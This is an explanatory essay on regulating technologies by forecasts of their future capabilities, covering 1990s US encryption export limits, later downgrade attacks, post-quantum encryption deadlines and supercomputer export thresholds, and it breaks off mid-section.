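# Regulating Technology on Forecasts of What It Will Do: The Historical Record and Its Lessons for Frontier AI

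## What does it mean to regulate a capability that does not exist yet?

A forecast-based rule is a law or regulation whose content or timing depends at least partly on what policymakers expect a technology to do later. Governments have written such rules for encryption, fast computers, genetic tests, biometric identification (recognising people by face, fingerprint or voice), self-driving cars, car exhausts, laser weapons and, more recently, frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). In several of these cases, nobody could yet buy or use what the rule governed.

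Most technology law addresses harms that already exist. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on forty years of managing environmental and safety hazards, describes environmental regulation as often stuck catching up. Governments started cleaning up cars, for example, only after manufacturers had put millions of dirty ones on the road. Regulators in that position may disagree about how strict a rule should be, but they can measure the emissions.

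A third kind of rule covers future technology without predicting any particular development. Lawmakers write it in technology-neutral terms. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI governance, describes this approach as regulating the uses and effects of technologies broadly, without singling out specific ones. The US Copyright Act of 1976, for instance, protects works fixed in any medium "now known or later developed". Such wording can still rest on an unstated prediction. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, point out that courts have struggled to apply that phrase to works people make with AI because the drafters built their own period's assumptions about technology into supposedly neutral language.

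The boundaries between these three kinds of rule are blurry, and many statutes mix them. A rough test is to imagine that the technology stopped improving on the day the rule passed. A rule about a present harm would still be fully justified, and a technology-neutral rule would only contain some unneeded wording. A forecast-based rule would lose part or all of its justification.

### Three kinds of forecast

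The predictions behind these rules differ in what they are about.

- A hazard forecast predicts that a technology will become able to cause a given harm: for example, that insurers will one day use cheap genetic tests to turn healthy people away.
- An availability forecast predicts that a product will become so common that controlling it is futile: for example, that shops all over the world will soon sell computers as fast as the ones a government wants to keep at home.
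- A compliance forecast predicts that industry will be able to meet a standard it cannot meet today: for example, that carmakers will manage to build engines far cleaner than any now on sale.

People usually cite hazard forecasts to argue for a rule and availability forecasts to argue for loosening one. Compliance forecasts mostly determine how strict a standard can be and when it can take effect. One rule may depend on several forecasts being right. A limit on computer exports, for example, makes sense only if fast machines will help a rival's weapons designers and the rival cannot buy the machines elsewhere, and either forecast can be wrong even if the other is right.

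### Why act before the evidence is in?

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the standard account of the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that society can still control a technology in its early stages, but knows too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The consequences are hard to foresee because young technologies keep changing, and many of their effects appear only after people have adopted them widely and rearranged their lives around them. By then, firms, workers and customers have a stake in keeping things as they are, which makes control harder. Collingridge called this condition entrenchment.

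Lawmakers who write a forecast-based rule try to make up for missing knowledge with a prediction, so that they can act while the technology is still easy to change.

Collingridge was wary of prediction. According to Genus and Stirling's reconstruction, he advised keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions with a low "control cost", his term for what it takes to remedy a decision that proves mistaken. He also thought people could avoid big mistakes by studying similar past decisions, even when they knew little about the technology at hand. That is a good reason to look at old rules for computers and cars before writing new ones for AI.

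The dilemma has also proved less crippling than its starkest versions imply. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that industrial democracies have managed many new technologies well, especially those that cause harm in familiar ways. A new engine, for example, emits gases that chemists already understand. These countries have done worse when the mechanism of harm is new, when the risk depends heavily on how people respond to the technology, or when the capability is diffuse and hard to define. On that account, it should be easier to forecast the harm from exhaust fumes than the harm from general-purpose computing.

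A second reason to legislate for future technology is that law is slow, which scholars call the pacing problem. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) describes how the problem has worsened as science and technology have sped up and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to react. The laws they produce also tend to assume that technology will not change. Even a legislator who cares only about current machines has to consider later ones, because those will be on sale when the law takes effect.

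Collingridge's dilemma also applies to rules, because they become entrenched too. Dickinson and Frazier call statutes "sticky" because, once a law is in force, businesses reorganise around it and a compliance industry grows up with an interest in its survival. Lawmakers know least about a technology early on, when they set the terms that later lawmakers will find hardest to change.

### How long does a fixed limit last?

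Many forecast-based rules contain a threshold, a number or described ability above which extra duties apply. When the number is fixed and the technology grows steadily, simple arithmetic gives its lifetime. Suppose a quantity such as computing speed doubles every D years, and lawmakers set the limit at k times today's level. After t years the quantity stands at 2^(t/D) times today's level. It reaches the limit when 2^(t/D) = k, which gives

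t = D × log₂(k).

The term log₂(k) is the number of doublings needed to multiply something by k. A limit set at 8 times today's level is three doublings away, so if the level doubles every year, it will reach the limit in three years.

The best-known doubling time in technology comes from Moore's law. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the period to about two years. With a two-year doubling time, the same limit would last six years. The limit's lifetime is proportional to the doubling time, so if a legislature assumes two years and the true figure is one, the limit will last half as long as planned.

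Setting a higher limit adds surprisingly little time before the technology reaches it. Raising the limit from 8 to 16 times today's level adds one doubling, and even a limit 1,000 times today's level is only about ten doublings away. Delay in enacting the law has a large effect by comparison. If drafters set the limit at 8 times the level of current machines and the law takes two years to come into force, a technology that doubles yearly will reach the limit just one year later.

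The effect of reaching a threshold depends on its purpose. Some thresholds are set above every existing system to catch the first few that arrive. Most AI compute thresholds, which count the arithmetic used to train a model, are of this kind, and they begin to work when a system crosses them. Other thresholds separate rare, powerful machines from ordinary ones, and they fail when ordinary machines cross. The same formula gives the crossing date in both cases. Suppose the best machine will cross in three years, ordinary machines have one thirty-second of its power, and both double in power every year. Ordinary machines will then cross in year eight, five years after the best one. Between the two crossings, the rule covers roughly the machines it was meant to cover, and after the second it covers nearly all machines.

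This assumes that growth is steady, which is only approximately true of real technologies, and that the number keeps meaning the same thing. A threshold usually measures something easy to count as a proxy for what lawmakers care about, such as computing speed for military usefulness. If engineers learn to get the same dangerous result from half as much computing, the limit has weakened even though no machine has crossed it. Growth can also undermine a limit that everyone obeys. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival powers that agree to pause frontier AI, and finds that as computing grows during the pause, a cheater could catch up with the paused frontier faster, leaving the other side less time to respond.

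### Telling a good forecast from a good rule

Four questions bring out most of what matters about a forecast-based rule once some years have passed.

1. Did the capability arrive, and if so when, and in the form the rule's authors foresaw?
2. Did the rule change what anybody did?
3. What did it cost, counting products that nobody made or sold because of it?
4. Could lawmakers correct it when they saw a mistake?

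Only the first of these is about the forecast. It includes timing and form because a prediction can be right about a capability but wrong by fifteen years, or wrong about who ends up using it. The fourth applies to the law itself Collingridge's point that a technology becomes hard to control once it is established. Some drafters provide for correction with a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Network Law Review's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* recommends leaving technical thresholds to secondary rules, which officials can amend without reopening the statute. Neither device ensures that a rule will be corrected. Marchant and colleagues note that legislatures often renew expiring laws without closely examining how they have worked, so we should ask whether anyone did correct the rule as well as whether they could have.

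Judging the forecast and the rule separately gives four possible results. There are examples of each, though not all of them are clear-cut.

Civil aviation comes close to pairing a sound forecast with a sound rule. The industry assumes that parts and people will fail, so it builds layers of backup into aircraft, procedures and training. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes decades of declining fatal accidents to this approach and to the standard designs and competent operators that make it workable.

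Lawmakers can also write a bad rule from a sound forecast. The US Congress expected knowledge about ozone pollution to advance, so it required the Environmental Protection Agency to update its ozone standard periodically. But according to Marchant and colleagues, the same statute tied the requirements for meeting the standard to the existing version and made no allowance for a new one, so enforcing them unaltered after an update would have been absurd.

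The American swine flu campaign of 1976 is a clear case of a wrong forecast and a harmful measure, although it concerned a disease rather than a technology. Officials prepared for an epidemic that never came, and their measures led to some deaths.

The remaining combination, a wrong forecast and a useful rule, is the most awkward. In the early 1960s President John F. Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, counts only ten that have ever acquired them, although dozens could have. Kennedy's forecast may have been wrong because governments took it seriously, negotiated the 1968 non-proliferation treaty and restricted the trade in nuclear material.

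### Why the record is hard to read

The low number of nuclear states shows at most that the rules may have worked, because the number would also be low if Kennedy had been too pessimistic from the start. Evidence about how states behaved is more useful than the count. South Africa, for example, built a nuclear arsenal and then dismantled it, and historians can investigate why. Such evidence may still give a mixed answer. Vermeer judges that Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s for sharing civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up the spread of weapons but also produced important parts of the system that now restrains it.

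Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners expected demand to grow and built power stations as a precaution. Demand then grew because consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, so a later check would have found the forecast correct. Compliance forecasts are especially prone to this because a firm deadline gives industry a reason to invent whatever it needs to meet it.

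Attempts to count past mistakes run into the same trouble. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation of health and environmental risks. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the suspected risk was absent. Four cases qualified: swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier publication of the same count for using criteria that labelled highly uncertain risks as "real" without any demonstrated harm. The objection is reasonable because the science remained unsettled in about a third of the 88 cases, and the definition kept all of these from counting as mistakes. Four is better read as a minimum, which could rise to thirty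 or so if the suspected risks in all the unsettled cases proved absent. Because the list came from critics' complaints, it also can't show how often regulation in general is mistaken.

The historical record is also skewed by which cases people remember. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws on reactions to the printing press, magazines and the elevator to argue that lawmakers habitually panic about new technology. The European Environment Agency's first volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) consists of cases in which governments ignored a warning and people or nature suffered. Its editors asked industry for examples of the opposite error but, Hansen and Tickner report, received no suitable ones. Both collections contain many real failures, but their cases were selected by outcome, so neither is likely to include a rule that quietly worked, or one that had no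 effect and bothered nobody.

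## What happened to encryption rules as code-breaking power grew?

For most of the 1990s the United States limited the strength of the encryption its companies could sell abroad. Officials set the limit as a key length in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work an attacker has to do.

Encryption scrambles a message using a secret number, the key, and anyone who has the key can unscramble it. If the method has no weakness, an eavesdropper can only try one key after another until the message becomes readable, which is called a brute-force search. A key of n bits can take 2^n values, and on average the searcher finds the right one about halfway through. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion values and a 56-bit key about 72,000 trillion, which is 2^16, or 65,536, times as many. A machine that finds a 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years to find a 56-bit key.

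Attackers can split the search for a key among as many machines as they can get, because each machine tests its own share of the keys independently. For defenders, encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one, according to *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996). Engineers who were free to choose therefore had no technical reason to stop at 40 bits.

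### From munition to retail product

After the Second World War nearly all the buyers of encryption equipment were governments, so the United States put it on the munitions list alongside weapons. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2005) describe how the State Department licensed each export individually, with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Exporters had to name the final customer, which companies selling through dealers often couldn't do. The department could also refuse a licence even if the customer could easily buy the same equipment in another country.

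This system became harder to maintain once businesses wanted encryption too. In 1977 the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a published method with a 56-bit key, to protect its sensitive but unclassified data. Programmers around the world soon wrote software versions of it. American companies could sell DES products at home but could not export them, except in special cases such as banking.

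In 1992 a congressman introduced a bill to free the export of any commercially available encryption program, and the administration offered a compromise. Reason's *Code Words* (1992) describes the agreement the administration reached with the Software Publishers Association on July 17. Companies could export mass-market software fairly easily if it used one of two approved encryption methods, RC2 or RC4, both owned by RSA Data Security. The key could be no longer than 40 bits, the most the NSA would accept, according to Garfinkel's *NSA allows encryption*.

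The 40-bit figure was low from the start. Garfinkel reported an estimate that a computer executing 100 million instructions per second would need a year to break a 40-bit message. An executive at the computer maker NeXT calculated that a few hundred of its workstations could do it in a day. Diffie and Landau put the time at a month or so on a single personal computer. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study that Congress had requested, the study committee looked for an analytical basis for the figure, found none, and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

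Reason's account of the deal mentions no schedule or formula for raising the limit as computers got faster, only that industry officials could meet the NSA twice a year to ask for more liberal rules. The National Research Council's chronology lists several relaxations between 1993 and early 1996, including quicker licensing and an exemption for travellers carrying encryption for their own use, but the 40-bit limit for ordinary software stayed in place. In 1995 the administration proposed allowing 64 bits, on condition that users' keys be "escrowed", meaning that someone else would hold a copy which the government could obtain.

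An automatic increase would not have helped much. Computing power per dollar was doubling about every 18 months, so a limit that kept pace would have risen by only three bits between July 1992 and the end of 1996, from 40 to 43. The 40-bit limit was already inadequate in 1992, and the higher limit would have been just as inadequate by the end of 1996.

The detailed conditions for approval were in a State Department document that officials could change without asking for public comment, so the rule was not hard to amend. But officials had no duty to review it and, given the NSA's aims, little wish to. Products on the Commerce Department's separate list of civilian goods with military uses were in a better position, because the law required officials to review that list periodically and consider whether foreign companies sold equivalents.

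Some companies bargained for individual exceptions. In January 1996 IBM won permission to export a 64-bit version of its Lotus Notes software by giving the government a way to read 24 bits of each key, according to IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996). American agencies still had to find only 40 bits, while other eavesdroppers had to find all 64, about 17 million times as much work.

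On December 30, 1996, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) changed the general rule by moving control of most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products quite freely if they promised to develop "key recovery" systems, largely a new name for escrow. The policy depended on a forecast about the market. In opposing a bill to lift the controls, the Department of Justice predicted that market forces would make key recovery the industry's de facto standard.

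Thirty-seven companies filed plans to build such products, which they had to do to get an export licence. Officials took the filings as evidence that the policy was working, but the filings showed little about what customers wanted. In September 1998 the administration dropped the condition for 56-bit exports. Diffie and Landau call the change "too little, too late", because customers had come to expect 128-bit keys.

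A year later a bill to loosen the controls had passed five committees of the House of Representatives. The administration announced it would rewrite the regulations itself, which gave the industry most of what it wanted and let the administration keep control of the details. Under the rules of January 14, 2000, key length was no longer a major factor. Companies could export retail products of any strength after a single technical review, which the government was supposed to finish within 30 days. The government kept tighter controls on sales to foreign governments and on equipment for protecting whole communications networks.

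Diffie and Landau give several reasons for the retreat. The internet had created a demand for encryption that officials could not ignore. Volunteers around the world were writing open-source software, which anyone may copy and alter, so there was often no manufacturer to license. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student, had persuaded two courts that publishing encryption code was protected speech. The armed forces also wanted to save money by buying commercial software, and manufacturers had little incentive to make that software secure if they could not export it.

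### What the government was trying to keep

Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council's committee that their ability to intercept communications would inevitably decline. They wanted export controls to delay the spread of strong encryption, and they wanted to use the licensing process to learn about and influence the products companies were developing. They did not expect to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands permanently, a goal that would make the controls look foolish.

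A 40-bit limit also suited intelligence collection that sorts messages as they are intercepted. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select a passing message for recording or discard it. If enough people use encryption that takes an hour to break, this sorting fails, even though an analyst could still read any one message. For the NSA, therefore, allowing 40 bits was a real concession.

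The government also wanted police to have access to encrypted communications. In 1993 it introduced the Clipper system, which used 80-bit keys and gave officials a way to decrypt what users sent. Few customers bought it. As the decade went on, officials talked less about foreign intelligence and more about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, and their proposals shifted towards court-ordered access to individual messages. The Department of Justice argued that lifting the controls would spread "unbreakable encryption" and endanger the public. The forecast was largely right about the technology, since strong encryption did become ordinary, but it is much harder to say how much this has hampered investigations. Diffie and Landau doubt that wiretapping was ever indispensable against these crimes, and point out that investigators often learn more from who is communicating with whom.

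Whether the delay worked depends on what counts as available foreign encryption. Walker (1993), a former NSA employee who ran a security company and testified to Congress on behalf of software publishers, presented a survey that found 264 foreign encryption products, 123 of which used DES. His team ordered several, and they arrived within days. The National Research Council accepted that such products were easy to find but thought they posed a limited threat to intelligence collection. Most were separate security programs, which people used less than encryption built into a word processor or web browser, and very few foreign companies offered the built-in kind. Several of the foreign products the Council's committee examined also had basic flaws, such as accepting keys one character long, although the committee had no reason to think their American equivalents were better.

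The committee concluded that the controls had significantly slowed the use of encryption around the world. Major powers, however, already used practically unbreakable systems of their own design. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because few Americans used encryption either, even though no law prohibited it.

Part of the reason was that the export rules also affected products at home. Companies that earned half their revenue abroad preferred to make one version of each program, and it had to be exportable. Netscape, for example, sold a boxed browser in the United States that could use 128-bit keys, but far more Americans used the downloadable version, which was limited to 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it too. The FBI told the committee that export controls may well have slowed the sale of encryption within the United States.

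The commercial cost is harder to measure. Walker's company produced a 40-bit version of its secure email program, got approval to export it and could not find any customers. It then hired British scientists to write a full-strength version in Britain. Walker also cited a computer company that had lost two European sales worth about $80 million in total. But the National Research Council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, partly because there was no record of customers who never approached an American supplier.

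Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members had received security clearances, and many opponents of the controls expected it to side with the government. Instead, it found that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages and recommended that DES products be easy to export. I think its reasoning holds up well, since it acknowledged that the controls had a real effect and still concluded that they did too much harm.

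### A forecast that anyone could check

In January 1996, while the 40-bit limit was still in force, Blaze and six other cryptographers and computer scientists published a report estimating what it cost to break keys of different lengths. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group with an interest in the answer, had paid for the one-day meeting behind the report, but the report gave chip prices and speeds that others could check.

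They considered three kinds of equipment. An attacker could borrow idle time on ordinary computers, buy field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs, general-purpose chips that the buyer can rewire for one task), or commission custom chips. These were their estimates for late 1995:

| Attacker | Budget | Equipment | Time to find a 40-bit key | Time to find a 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual hacker | Almost nothing | Borrowed computer time | 1 week | Infeasible |
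| Individual hacker | $400 | FPGA | 5 hours | 38 years |
| Small business | $10,000 | FPGAs | 12 minutes | 556 days |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | FPGAs | 24 seconds | 19 days |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | Custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| Big company | $10 million | Custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | Custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds |

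If it ran constantly for three years, the $400 chip would find 40-bit keys for about eight cents each. Experience already supported the estimates for 40 bits. The National Research Council reports that Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a 40-bit message in eight days in 1995 using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. A student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in January 1996 with one $83,000 graphics computer. A year later Ian Goldberg, a student at the University of California, took three and a half hours, and told the Dutch magazine Computable that the system was ridiculously weak.

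Blaze and colleagues recommended keys of at least 75 bits for protection against the richest attackers. An attacker with $10 million would need about six years to find a key of that length, and one with $300 million would need 70 days and spend about $19 million per key. For secrets that had to last 20 years, Blaze and colleagues added one bit for each expected doubling of code-breaking power. Doubling every 18 months gave 13.3 bits, which they rounded up to 14 for a total of 89, and they recommended 90. Doubling every two years would have added only ten bits.

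The NSA apparently disagreed. In June 1996 an unsigned paper circulated in Congress, and Blaze (1996) published its text with a reply in *NSA response to key length report*. The paper argued that the estimates left out about $10 million in development costs for the first machine, as well as the problems of heat and of connecting thousands of chips. It also put the price of a custom chip at about $1,000, not the $10 assumed in the January report. Blaze and Diffie replied that the $10 figure came from a manufacturer's quotation, and that chips searching for keys do not need to communicate with each other.

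In June 1997, volunteers found a DES key after about three months by pooling the spare time of thousands of ordinary computers over the internet. The January report had called this infeasible for a hacker with borrowed computer time, so it had underestimated code-breaking power on this point.

Blaze and colleagues had overestimated how quickly custom chips could find a DES key, putting the time at three hours for $300,000. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. Its 1,856 custom chips tested about 90 billion keys a second, so an average search would have taken four and a half days. The whole machine cost roughly $135 per chip, far more than the earlier estimate of $10 and far less than that of $1,000. The NSA paper was right that engineering adds to the cost, but the complete machine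 cost a fortieth of what the paper had allowed for development alone. Two months later, the government dropped the key-recovery condition on 56-bit exports.

The January report had also predicted that in ten years $10,000 worth of FPGAs would find a DES key in less than a week. In 2006 researchers at the universities of Bochum and Kiel built COPACABANA, a machine with 120 FPGAs that cost about $10,000. It found a key in nine days on average, and improvements cut this to 6.4 days within a year. Going from 556 days to nine takes almost six doublings in speed, or one about every 21 months. The forecast had assumed 18 months, and this small error made only a small difference to the result.

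The 90-bit recommendation was never properly tested, because the standard that replaced DES in 2001 used keys of at least 128 bits. Bitcoin mining gives a rough idea of how secure 90-bit keys would have been. In early 2016 the world's miners together performed about 10^18 calculations a second on specialised chips, or around 2^85 a year. If each calculation had tested one key instead, finding a 90-bit key would have taken about 16 years on average.

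### Weak keys that outlived the rule

The 1992 arrangement also limited the public keys that exportable software could use to set up an encrypted conversation to 512 bits, according to the National Research Council. This limit did its worst damage after the rule had ended. Before two computers can encrypt a conversation, they need to agree on a key, and they usually do so with public-key cryptography, which lets strangers set up a secret over an open line. It relies on mathematical problems that have known shortcuts, such as finding the prime factors of a large number, so it needs much longer keys than the encryption that follows.

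To comply with export limits on encryption, programmers in the 1990s built weaker "export-grade" options into the protocols that protect web traffic. A browser and a server would choose an option both supported. Academic researchers factored a 512-bit number of the kind used in export-grade encryption in 1999, and the limits ended a few months later, but many server operators left the old options switched on.

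In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a server altered the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug, even though they had not requested it. By then anyone could rent enough computing power to factor such a key within hours for about $100. Many servers used the same weak key for long periods, so factoring one key could expose many connections. University of Michigan scans found that 36.7% of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable at the time of disclosure.

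Logjam followed in May 2015 and used the same trick against Diffie–Hellman, a different method of agreeing keys. This time the flaw was in the protocol itself, so even browsers without bugs were vulnerable. Most affected servers shared a few standard 512-bit numbers. After a week of preparatory calculations for one of these numbers, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. Among the million most popular web domains, 8.4% of those offering encrypted connections were vulnerable.

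The 40-bit options in an obsolete protocol also enabled an attack called DROWN, disclosed in 2016. About a third of all servers offering encrypted web connections were vulnerable to it.

These percentages measure exposure, and nobody knows how many people were harmed. Careless maintenance is partly to blame, since operators had 15 years to remove the options. But the options existed only because of the export rules, and the people at risk in 2015 included the Americans the rules were supposed to protect. An assessment made in 2000, when the limits ended, would have missed this risk.

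### Requiring new encryption before the machine exists

The export limits capped the strength of encryption, but governments are now requiring stronger encryption to protect against a quantum computer that could break current encryption, which nobody has yet built.

The machine is a large quantum computer, which would use the physics of very small systems to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that such a computer could quickly solve the problems behind today's public-key cryptography. Because this would be a shortcut rather than a faster brute-force search, adding a few bits to the key would not help. Blaze and colleagues had warned that their figures assumed attackers would find no shortcuts, which cryptographers consider "a rash assumption". Ordinary secret keys of the kind they studied are much less vulnerable to quantum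 computers, so the new rules mainly concern the public-key step.

The main argument against waiting until a quantum computer is closer is that an adversary can record encrypted messages today and read them once the machine exists. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". A message sent this year that must stay secret for 20 years is already at risk if the machine will arrive in 15.

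Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, turned this into a simple test. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years it will take to switch to new encryption, and z the number of years until the machine arrives. There is a problem if

x + y > z.

An organisation that takes y years to switch will send its last message under the old encryption in year y. If its messages must stay secret for x years, that one must stay secret until year x + y. Suppose a company needs ten years of secrecy, will take eight years to switch and expects the machine in 15. Its last message under the old encryption must stay secret until year 18, three years after the machine arrives, so an adversary will be able to read messages sent between years five and eight while they still matter. If the machine arrives in nine years instead, even messages the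 company sent in the past year are at risk. A shop that also takes eight years to switch, but needs to protect payment details for only one year, would be safe in both cases.

The test is useful because z is the least certain of the three numbers. A hospital that must protect records for 30 years should start switching now whether the machine comes in 10 years or 25. Past experience also suggests that y is large. Triple DES, a strengthened form of the 1977 standard, remained acceptable for protecting new US government data until the end of 2023. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, are mostly different because no one can forge them this way until a working machine exists. For them, the main requirement is to finish switching before then.

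The United States set its main deadlines between 2022 and 2024:

- A presidential memorandum of May 2022 made 2035 the target for removing as much of the quantum risk from federal systems as feasible.
- The NSA's timetable for national security systems, first published in September 2022 and clarified since, requires most new equipment to support the new methods from January 2027. Most categories of product must use them exclusively by dates between 2030 and 2033.
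- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. That November it proposed discouraging the most common strength of existing public-key encryption after 2030 and prohibiting all the vulnerable methods after 2035.

Two presidents have already adjusted the programme. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to start requiring post-quantum encryption in new contracts as suitable products became available. President Trump removed that instruction in June 2025 but kept a January 2030 deadline for agencies to support a newer version of the main web encryption protocol that the post-quantum methods need.

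Estimates of the quantum computer needed to break encryption have meanwhile fallen sharply. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå of Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology calculated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key, a standard size for public-key encryption, would take 20 million qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) running for eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney cut the estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week. Part of the saving came from letting the machine run longer, and the rest from better algorithms and error correction. IBM's largest quantum chip in 2023 had only 1,121 qubits, but the gap was narrowing as chips grew and the estimated number of qubits needed fell. A forecast based only on hardware growth would have missed the second change.

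Gidney did not expect a large enough quantum computer to exist by 2030. He still supported NIST's proposed dates because he thought security should not depend on progress being slow.

If a quantum computer that can break current encryption comes late or never, much of the money spent preparing for it will have been wasted. In 2024 the White House estimated that moving federal civilian systems to new encryption methods would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years. The new methods may also have undiscovered flaws, because cryptographers have studied them for less time. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate in NIST's selection process, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Many engineers therefore combine an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both.

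The rules account for only part of the progress so far. By October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic reaching Cloudflare, a company that handles connections for millions of websites, used post-quantum key agreement. Browser makers had turned it on by default years before any of the federal deadlines for exclusive use, though they relied on methods from a public competition that NIST opened in 2016. The move to post-quantum signatures has been much slower, partly because they are considerably larger than existing ones and every certificate authority, browser and server has to handle them.

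## Could export limits on computers keep up with faster machines?

The volunteers who found a DES key in 1997 divided the search among thousands of ordinary computers. The same technique helped undermine another set of American export rules, which required companies to get a licence to sell computers above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia. Officials raised the speed limit seven times between 1994 and 2002. They justified the 1996 and 2002 increases largely with availability forecasts, and auditors later checked the evidence for both.

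### Why governments controlled computer speed

McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) point out in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that the designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules, so a country can build a crude weapon without a supercomputer. Smaller and more advanced weapons take far more calculation. A country that has already tested weapons can also use the results to simulate explosions on computers, which lets it hold fewer tests and hide its progress.

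According to the General Accounting Office (GAO) report *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998), an audit for the US Senate, the Department of Energy concluded that fast computers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially under a ban on testing. A new nuclear state could design its simple weapons on personal computers. Code-breakers, submarine hunters and aircraft designers also wanted fast machines. But a companion GAO audit found that, outside nuclear weapons, officials had not worked out how particular countries might use such computers, or at what speeds.

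The United States and its allies had coordinated their export controls since 1949 through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its members kept a common list of restricted goods and could stop one another's exports to the Soviet bloc. When Japanese companies began making supercomputers in the early 1980s, the United States negotiated a separate agreement with Japan, which at first covered about ten machines by name.

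CoCom ended in 1994 because its members no longer agreed on which countries to restrict. Its replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, had 33 members by 2002 and was much looser. Members agree on a list and report their sales, but each government makes its own licensing decisions, so one may allow a sale that another has just refused.

In 1991 the United States and Japan replaced their list of named machines with a number, 195 MTOPS. An official could work out a computer's MTOPS rating from its hardware without running a program. The formula multiplied the number of results a processor could produce each second by a factor for the length of the numbers it worked on. A processor that produced 500 million results a second rated 500 MTOPS if it worked on 64-bit numbers and 333 if it worked on 32-bit numbers. For a machine with several processors, the formula combined their ratings. The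 total was a theoretical maximum. Real programs ran more slowly, and how much more slowly depended on the program, the memory and the connections between processors.

### A limit that doubled about every year

These were the speeds above which an exporter needed a licence to sell to countries such as China and Russia. From 1996 to 2000, a lower limit applied to military buyers and weapons programmes.

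| Change announced or issued | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The last figure is 974 times the first, or 9.9 doublings in the ten and a half years from mid-1991 to January 2002. That is one doubling about every 13 months, compared with about every 18 months for computing power per dollar. The rates differ partly because manufacturers were fitting more processors into each machine as well as making each processor faster.

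The military limit rose fastest, doubling about every 11 months between January 1996 and January 2002, while the civilian limit doubled about every 15. The gap arose because officials stopped distinguishing between military and civilian buyers in 2000. The limits also rose in bursts. The civilian limit stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years, then rose 27-fold in two and a half years.

Without these increases, the rule would soon have covered office equipment. In 1998 a personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip rated 408 MTOPS, more than twice the threshold for a supercomputer until early 1994. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that by 2004 most new desktop computers rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 limits, an exporter would have needed a licence to sell any of these to a military buyer in China, and many of them to a civilian buyer there.

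### The Stanford forecast

Early in 1995 the Clinton administration began reviewing the limit, and the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study from Stanford University. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, started from three premises, all of which had to hold for a speed limit to be worthwhile:

1. There are problems of great importance to national security that people cannot solve, or can solve only badly, without fast computers.
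2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military skill to work on these problems.
3. Fast computers have features that make effective control possible.

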